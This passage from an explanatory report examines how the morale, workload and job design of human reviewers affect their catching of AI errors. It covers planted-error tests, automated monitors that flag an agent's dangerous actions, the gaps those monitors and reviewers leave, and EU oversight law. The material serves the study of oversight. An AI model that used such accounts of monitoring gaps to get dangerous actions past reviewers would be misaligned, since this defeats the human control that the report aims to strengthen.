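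In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) came close to testing both whether working with AI lowers morale and whether lower morale makes oversight worse. They analysed results from 274 people who each supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a low battery or strong winds. Participants had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. Everyone saw six possible actions, but for some people the AI blocked all but four, two or one of them. In the nine emergencies that the drone could survive, the AI never blocked the right action.

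People with only one action to choose from felt less autonomous than everyone else. They also found the work less meaningful than people with all six actions did, and this gap grew during the session. Yet the people with one action were the most accurate, because that action was the right one. De Vreede and colleagues, whose experiment the paper describes, likewise found that people with constant AI support felt less autonomous but performed better than people who chose when to see it. When an AI is right, taking away people's choices can improve results while lowering morale.

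The other participants could make mistakes, so their results are more useful for judging whether morale affects accuracy. Those who found the work more meaningful were no more accurate. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of meaning was associated with accuracy about one percentage point lower, which could easily be chance. Motivation made no difference to accuracy either. People who scored higher on meaning and motivation took slightly longer to decide, by about a tenth of a second or less per point, so they may have tried harder.

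By contrast, each extra point of autonomy went with accuracy about five percentage points higher. But participants rated their autonomy after finding out whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two statements they rated was about being able to prevent crashes independently. So saving the drone could have made them feel autonomous, rather than autonomy improving their accuracy.

Because the AI never blocked the right action, participants had no AI errors to catch. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024) did test error detection, with a quality-control task in which people inspected snowshoes. During training, one group worked without AI, another could accept or reject an AI's decisions, and a third only carried them out. The AI then malfunctioned, and everyone had to find the errors without its help.

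People who had only carried out the AI's decisions found fewer errors than people who had been free to reject those decisions. The first group had also felt less autonomy during training and been less motivated by the meaning of the task. On its own, this comparison looks like evidence that lower morale leads to worse checking.

The group that trained without AI complicates this explanation. Its autonomy and motivation were not clearly higher than those of the group that carried out the AI's decisions, yet it later found errors about as well as the group that could reject the AI's decisions. Practice in making decisions explains these results better than motivation does. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 100 would provide because, judging by its degrees of freedom, the error-detection test included only about 33 of the 100 analysed participants.

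Both experiments lasted about one session. Workers who lose interest over months might change how they check in ways that volunteers in a short experiment would not.

In a case study by Strich and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues also describe, loan officers whose job had shrunk to entering data and passing on an AI's decisions began to manipulate the data to influence those decisions. They regained some control by corrupting the system's information instead of openly overruling its decisions. Few laboratory tasks would let participants react this way.

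### A rough calculation

A simple calculation can show how large an effect to expect. In Nikolova's study, people expected AI monitoring to make a factory worker's job less meaningful by 0.11 SD. If meaning affects the quality of checking, the predicted change is

change in quality = change in meaning × correlation between meaning and quality

*Influence of Burnout on Patient Safety* offers a stand-in for the correlation. Its meta-analysis linked burnout to patient safety with a "probability of superiority" of 66.4%. In a comparison of two groups, that would mean a randomly chosen member of the better group does better than a randomly chosen member of the other 66.4% of the time. With bell-shaped scores and two groups of equal size, this converts to a difference d and then to a correlation r:

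d = √2 × z(0.664) = 0.60

r = d ÷ √(d² + 4) = 0.29

The predicted fall in quality is therefore 0.11 × 0.29, or about 0.03 standard deviations. If catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across reviewers, a reviewer who used to catch 80% of errors would now catch about 79.7%.

The table compares this with two measured drops, one from Chandler and Kapelner's image labelling and one from Anthropic's test of approval prompts, where the catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%.

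| Cause | Fall in accuracy or catch rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Meaning falls by 0.11 SD, correlation of 0.29 | 0.3 |
| Meaning falls by 0.11 SD, perfect correlation | 1.1 |
| Meaning falls by 1 SD, correlation of 0.29 | 2.9 |
| Labelling more than ten images (measured) | 14 |
| Answering 50 or more approval prompts (measured) | 12 |

Even if meaning completely determined how well people checked, the average loss of meaning would worsen checking only about a tenth as much as repetition appears to. The repetition figures may be too high, because people who rush get through more images and prompts. But even if repetition caused only a third of each drop, that third would still be more than ten times the 0.3 points in the first row.

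Chandler and Kapelner provide a check that does not depend on a correlation. Telling people that they were helping cancer research raised their ratings of how meaningful the work was by roughly 0.7 SD and their accuracy by 0.7 points. If accuracy changes in proportion to meaning, a change of 0.11 SD in meaning would change accuracy by about 0.1 points, though the margin of error in the accuracy result means it could be as much as about 0.6 points.

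The calculation combines studies of different people and different tasks. The 0.11 SD is for an imagined worker monitored by an AI, and the correlation is for burnout in health workers. Nobody has measured either in people who review AI agents. Some people also lose far more than the average. The third row suggests that a reviewer whose sense of meaning collapsed might miss about three more errors in every hundred, which could matter a great deal in a hospital.

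Repetition and morale are also hard to separate completely, because repetition helps make work boring. If people's minds wander by the fiftieth approval prompt, as they did in the letter searches by Dewis and colleagues, part of the measured drop comes from boredom in that moment. A reviewer could feel that boredom every afternoon and still sincerely say in an annual survey that the job is worthwhile.

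## Changes to the job that may help morale and checking

Repetition seems to harm checking far more than a small loss of meaning does, so an employer who wants reviewers to catch more errors should look first at how repetitive their work is. Some changes to the job may also make it more pleasant. But researchers have rarely measured morale and checking in the same study, and a change that reviewers enjoy can still leave errors unnoticed.

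### Designing the overseer's job

*The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) sorts the features of a good job into five groups: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. Stimulating work has variety and problems to solve. Mastery means that people know what their role is and get feedback on how well they are doing it. Autonomous work gives people a say over timing and methods. Relational work includes support from colleagues and contact with the people the work helps. Tolerable work is free of overload and conflicting demands. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*, the model merges two older ones, one that left out workload and another that had grown to more than 30 features.

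Parker and Knight surveyed 573 workers three times. Each of the five groups of job characteristics predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through an intermediate factor such as finding the work meaningful. In a separate study of 108 employees, some of the scores were also associated with better performance ratings from their leaders. These studies covered work in general, so they can't show how many more AI errors a satisfied overseer would catch.

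Faas and colleagues ran four workshops with a total of 12 experienced markers, who had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which saved no work and left them frustrated. The participants then designed better interfaces on paper. The researchers applied the SMART model to oversight, using it and these designs to draw up twelve points for designers to consider.

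| SMART group | Points to consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for students who have only just failed |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Sorting and grouping answers before checking |
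| Relational | Contact with peers; with the people affected; with the AI | A board for sharing funny or strange answers |
| Tolerable | Manageable workload; no conflict between the person's role and the AI's | Asking the AI to mark again instead of correcting it by hand |

Some groups left out an "accept" button for each answer because deciding on every one drew them back into marking. One participant looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Looking for unfair fails gave the checking a purpose, but someone who looked only for those would miss marks that were too generous.

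The considerations can also conflict. Feedback that shows overseers how many answers they have left unchecked may make them think they should check everything. One group designed the AI as a penguin that danced at good answers. A friendly character might make the work less lonely, but it could also make people trust the AI too much. The workshops produced designs but did not test whether they improved morale or checking.

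### Eight tutors and six changes

Faas and colleagues tried several of these ideas with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations from a learning assistant that served 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week as well as teach and mark. If they all did only the minimum, they would have covered at most 480 conversations in twelve weeks, about a fifth of the 2,493 interactions the study counted. In week nine, the researchers made six changes.

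| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Seven of eight valued the control, and the task became more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
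| Save for later | Stored a conversation for another time | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who could not reply | Helped tutors target problems, but did little to connect them with students |
| Change to the AI | Revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | Made the purpose clearer, but tutors wanted it to happen continuously |

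Seven tutors reported more mastery afterwards and the eighth reported no change. In discussion, tutors had praised peer sharing, but all except one rated the task as no more relational than before. The researchers suggest that sharing made tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise gave them. Tutors also found the work slightly less tolerable over time, perhaps because their own courses got busier towards the end of term.

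These results are suggestive at best, because the study had only eight people, no comparison group and about three weeks of using the new interface. The filter was one of the most popular changes, but it could have made checking worse. Tutors used it to find the most stimulating conversations, and the assistant may have made its mistakes in dull ones. An employer could reduce that risk by letting reviewers choose part of their queue and assigning the rest at random.

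The interface couldn't solve the tutors' two most persistent complaints, which were that they couldn't see the effect of their feedback and that they had no agreed standard. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it, so the assistant seldom changed. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody in charge has to set the standard, because otherwise whichever tutor opens the conversation decides it.

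### Planting errors to keep checkers alert

Most airports already give baggage screeners feedback on their performance through threat image projection. The system inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener immediately learns whether they found or missed it. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) explains that screeners therefore see threats more often and get regular feedback, while the airport gets a record of each screener's catch rate.

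Laboratory research supports the idea, with one drawback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets and only one helped. In that one, people did 1,000 searches in which 2% of bags contained a target, interrupted by ten short bursts of searches in which half the bags did. They got feedback only during the bursts. They then missed no more targets in the ordinary searches than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms.

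Feedback after every search tends to raise people's criterion, but feedback given only during the bursts lowers it. Caruso and colleagues explain that this burst-only feedback leads people to expect more targets, and that this expectation carries over to later searches. Two later studies, one of professional baggage screeners and one of specialists who check for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved sensitivity.

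Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted cases could replace a second reader. Volunteers searched for a rare letter in one experiment and a simulated tumour in another. Either two people checked each image, or one person checked the images with enough planted targets added to raise the target frequency from 4% to 44%. In the tumour experiment, planted targets raised both hits and false alarms and left sensitivity about the same. In the letter experiment, people also took longer to decide that an image was clear, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. Chen and Howe had hoped to test the method in a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one.

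A firm could plant errors in an AI agent's work in the same way. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's own, because decoys help only when they belong to the same category as the real target. In Wolfe's experiments, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of searches did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planted errors also have to look natural. Riz à Porta and colleagues found visible flaws in about one in six of an airport's planted images, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that the miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8% without the badly aligned images, so the flaws made the test slightly too easy.

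Airport staff also screen a bag again after removing the planted image, because the bag could contain a real threat too. A firm would likewise have to restore the agent's original work and have someone check it.

Planting errors can make checking worth a worker's time. In the earlier example, checking stopped being worthwhile when fewer than about 4.2% of outputs were wrong. If the agent gets 1% wrong and the firm plants enough errors to bring the total to 5%, checking is worthwhile again, provided that missing a planted error is as bad for the worker as missing a real one.

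The method also lets a firm measure its reviewers' catch rate, which usage logs don't show. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. A firm with similar figures for its own reviewers could decide whether small errors matter enough to justify a second check.

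None of these studies measured morale. Regular feedback usually helps motivation, and catching a planted error could be a welcome break from dull work. But airports also use the test results to monitor their screeners. Reviewers who believe their employer is trying to trap them may resent the tests and may wrongly flag more good work to protect themselves.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

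Planted errors make reviewers expect problems. Another approach is to make reviewers commit to a view before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 people who worked on making meals lower in carbohydrates. In one design, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the others, they had to ask for the suggestion or wait for it.

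Taken together, the three designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing them a suggestion with an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. Faas and colleagues list this approach, known as cognitive forcing, as a way to make oversight more stimulating, but the experiment suggests many people would find it a nuisance.

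People who decide first can still follow bad advice. In the aircraft identification study, everyone chose an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and some still switched to a wrong one because of it. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of them when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong, so they made little use of good advice.

The approach suits short judgements, such as a grade or a reading of a scan. A lawyer who had to draft a contract before reading the AI's version would save no time. The lawyer could instead list the terms the contract must contain, then check the AI's version for them. That might preserve some independent judgement, but the experiments did not test it.

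### Fewer and larger decisions

Suppose a programmer has to answer 300 permission requests from an agent, and each answer takes ten seconds. That adds up to 50 minutes of clicking. In the same time, the programmer could give five minutes each to ten decisions, such as whether the plan is sensible, which files the agent may touch and whether the finished feature works.

Faas and colleagues draw on a distinction by Baum and Laux that favours this arrangement. It separates people who are a step in the process, because they have to approve every output, from people outside it who can correct it while it runs, review it afterwards or set limits beforehand. Routine approval provides no oversight. Setting limits may be the most varied of the outside jobs, but Faas and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied it as work.

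The tutors similarly suggested grouping conversations with the same problem and commenting once on each group, so they would not have to repeat themselves. They would then depend on the software to group and summarise the conversations correctly, and could miss an unusual mistake if it was grouped with ordinary ones.

Larger decisions also carry larger risks, since one careless approval of a plan can let through everything the agent does under it. Neither the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans nor Yan's experiment with fewer prompts shows that people make these larger decisions more carefully. Fewer prompts would almost certainly annoy programmers less, but it is not known whether programmers would also catch more of the agent's dangerous actions.

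### Breaks, rotation and limits on workload

EU rules already require baggage screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested this limit at an international airport for four months. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, they say the limit probably derives from laboratory research like Mackworth's.

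Researchers randomly assigned screeners either to keep the 20-minute limit or to work for up to an hour and stop when they felt tired, then analysed the 41 who had completed at least eight sessions. The researchers planted threats in about one image in 45 to measure how often screeners caught them.

| | 20-minute limit | Up to 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 19 | 22 |
| Average session | 20.8 minutes | 34.7 minutes |
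| Planted threats found | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 12.0% | 11.3% |

The longer sessions did no visible harm overall, although the results are compatible with a difference of about four percentage points in either direction. Screeners who could work longer also reported more engagement and no more distress or worry. They may have liked deciding when to stop, but they may also have enjoyed the quiet of the screening room or felt more involved in the research.

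Workload made more difference than time spent screening. The catch rate fell during long sessions only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from another airport, where screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of planted threats at first but 87% after half an hour. Busy screeners sped up and rejected fewer bags, which suggests they were saving effort.

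Breaks can still be worth having for the worker's sake. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that, in a 60-minute simulation, a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes reduced distress but made no difference to detection. This is one of the few results showing that a change can help morale without affecting checking.

For people who review AI outputs, a cap on reviews per hour therefore looks more promising than a fixed time limit. The right cap would differ between people. On average, screeners in the field study considered about 32 minutes ideal, but their answers varied widely. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rates as time, workload, time of day and date combined. But screeners spend a few seconds on each X-ray image, and reading a contract or a long piece of code may tire people in other ways.

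### A say for workers

The tutors were already swapping anonymised conversations through private channels before the researchers added peer sharing. They also asked for a common standard, which the lecturers had not supplied. An employer who consults reviewers early can learn about such workarounds and needs before writing the software.

Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) surveyed 5,334 workers in manufacturing and finance for the OECD. Where employers used AI, training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. This may be because better employers consult more. Better employers may also explain why workers who felt respected worried less about their jobs in Gallup's survey. The OECD asked about working conditions and performance, so its results do not show whether consulted workers catch more AI errors.

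Consulting reviewers could plausibly improve checking, because they know which alerts they ignore, which documents they skim and how long a proper check takes. They are more likely to admit this if it leads to a smaller queue rather than a reprimand.

### When a machine takes over routine approvals

The largest measured gain comes from removing people from the routine decision. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. People's remaining work depends on what happens to the actions the check flags.

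Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. An automated check flags nine of the ten, along with 40 (0.4%) of the safe ones. A person who reviews only the flagged actions sees 49 instead of 10,000, and 18% of them are dangerous instead of 0.1%. This largely removes the rarity that makes errors easy to miss, and the cases are likely to be more interesting.

But the reviewer can't find the tenth dangerous action, because the check never flagged it. Blocking all 49 flagged actions would stop the other nine without a reviewer, so the reviewer's contribution is to release the 40 safe ones. If the reviewer also releases two dangerous ones by mistake, three dangerous actions get through instead of one. Reading 500 randomly chosen unflagged actions would find the tenth only about 5% of the time.

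*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors already do most of the review of AI research work at the leading companies and pass possible problems to people. It proposes that companies plant flaws in the agents' activity and publish what share gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and how long after each action the correction came. No company had published such a test of its human reviewers. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the people behind the monitors add more than Anthropic's testers did.

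*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people need to stay closer to the work and judge what an agent is doing while it runs, because reviewing outputs does not reliably reveal its errors and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. This is a reason to keep human supervision, but not hundreds of approval prompts, which people answer badly.

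For routine approvals, the better catch rate from automation probably outweighs what people lose, since clicking through commands offers little meaning or practice. The case for automation is weaker for work that requires judgement, such as deciding whether a scientific result makes sense. Automating those checks too could leave reviewers feeling useless and, after a few years, unable to tell when the automated check is wrong.

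### What the AI Act asks of overseers and employers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, promoting, dismissing and evaluating workers. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the developers in Wu's survey who knew of security incidents did not review their agents' actions more closely.

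For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second check helps less if both people make the same mistakes. Chen and Howe describe earlier research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Before an employer uses such a system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Article 26 doesn't require the employer to consult them, although national law may.

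The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists, including employment and marking students' work. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. Many AI agents that write code or office documents will fall outside the high-risk category.

Neither article mentions boredom, morale or a maximum workload. A regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include enough time for each check, but the act doesn't specify how much. Langer, Lazar and Baum, whose work Faas and colleagues cite, argue that tests of compliance will have to consider the quality of the overseer's work.

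### Protection for people who override the software

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and taxi services. These companies must employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override the decisions. The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing this job. This protection could help checking, because someone who fears punishment for disagreeing with the software will want more evidence before speaking up.

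A person, not software, must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. At least every two years, the company must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. The representatives have a right to be consulted and can bring in an expert.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers can generally rely on a directive against a private company only through such a law, so an overseer who overrides the software in a country that missed the deadline may not have the new protection yet. Older national rules can cover some of the same matters. Since 2021, Spanish companies have had to tell works councils about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions, but that duty does not protect a person who overrides an algorithm.

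The directive goes further than the AI Act on workload and mental health. Companies must assess psychological and social risks from their automated systems and may not use those systems to put undue pressure on platform workers. These rules protect couriers and drivers, but office employees who review the software's decisions benefit mainly from the requirement that companies employ enough overseers.

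An older law, the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work, comes closest to dealing with a reviewer's boredom. It requires employers to adapt work to the individual, with a view to "alleviating monotonous work" and reducing its effect on health. This applies to someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day as much as to someone on an assembly line. But the directive's purpose is to protect workers' health, so an employer could comply by making the job less monotonous and still not know how many errors the reviewer misses.
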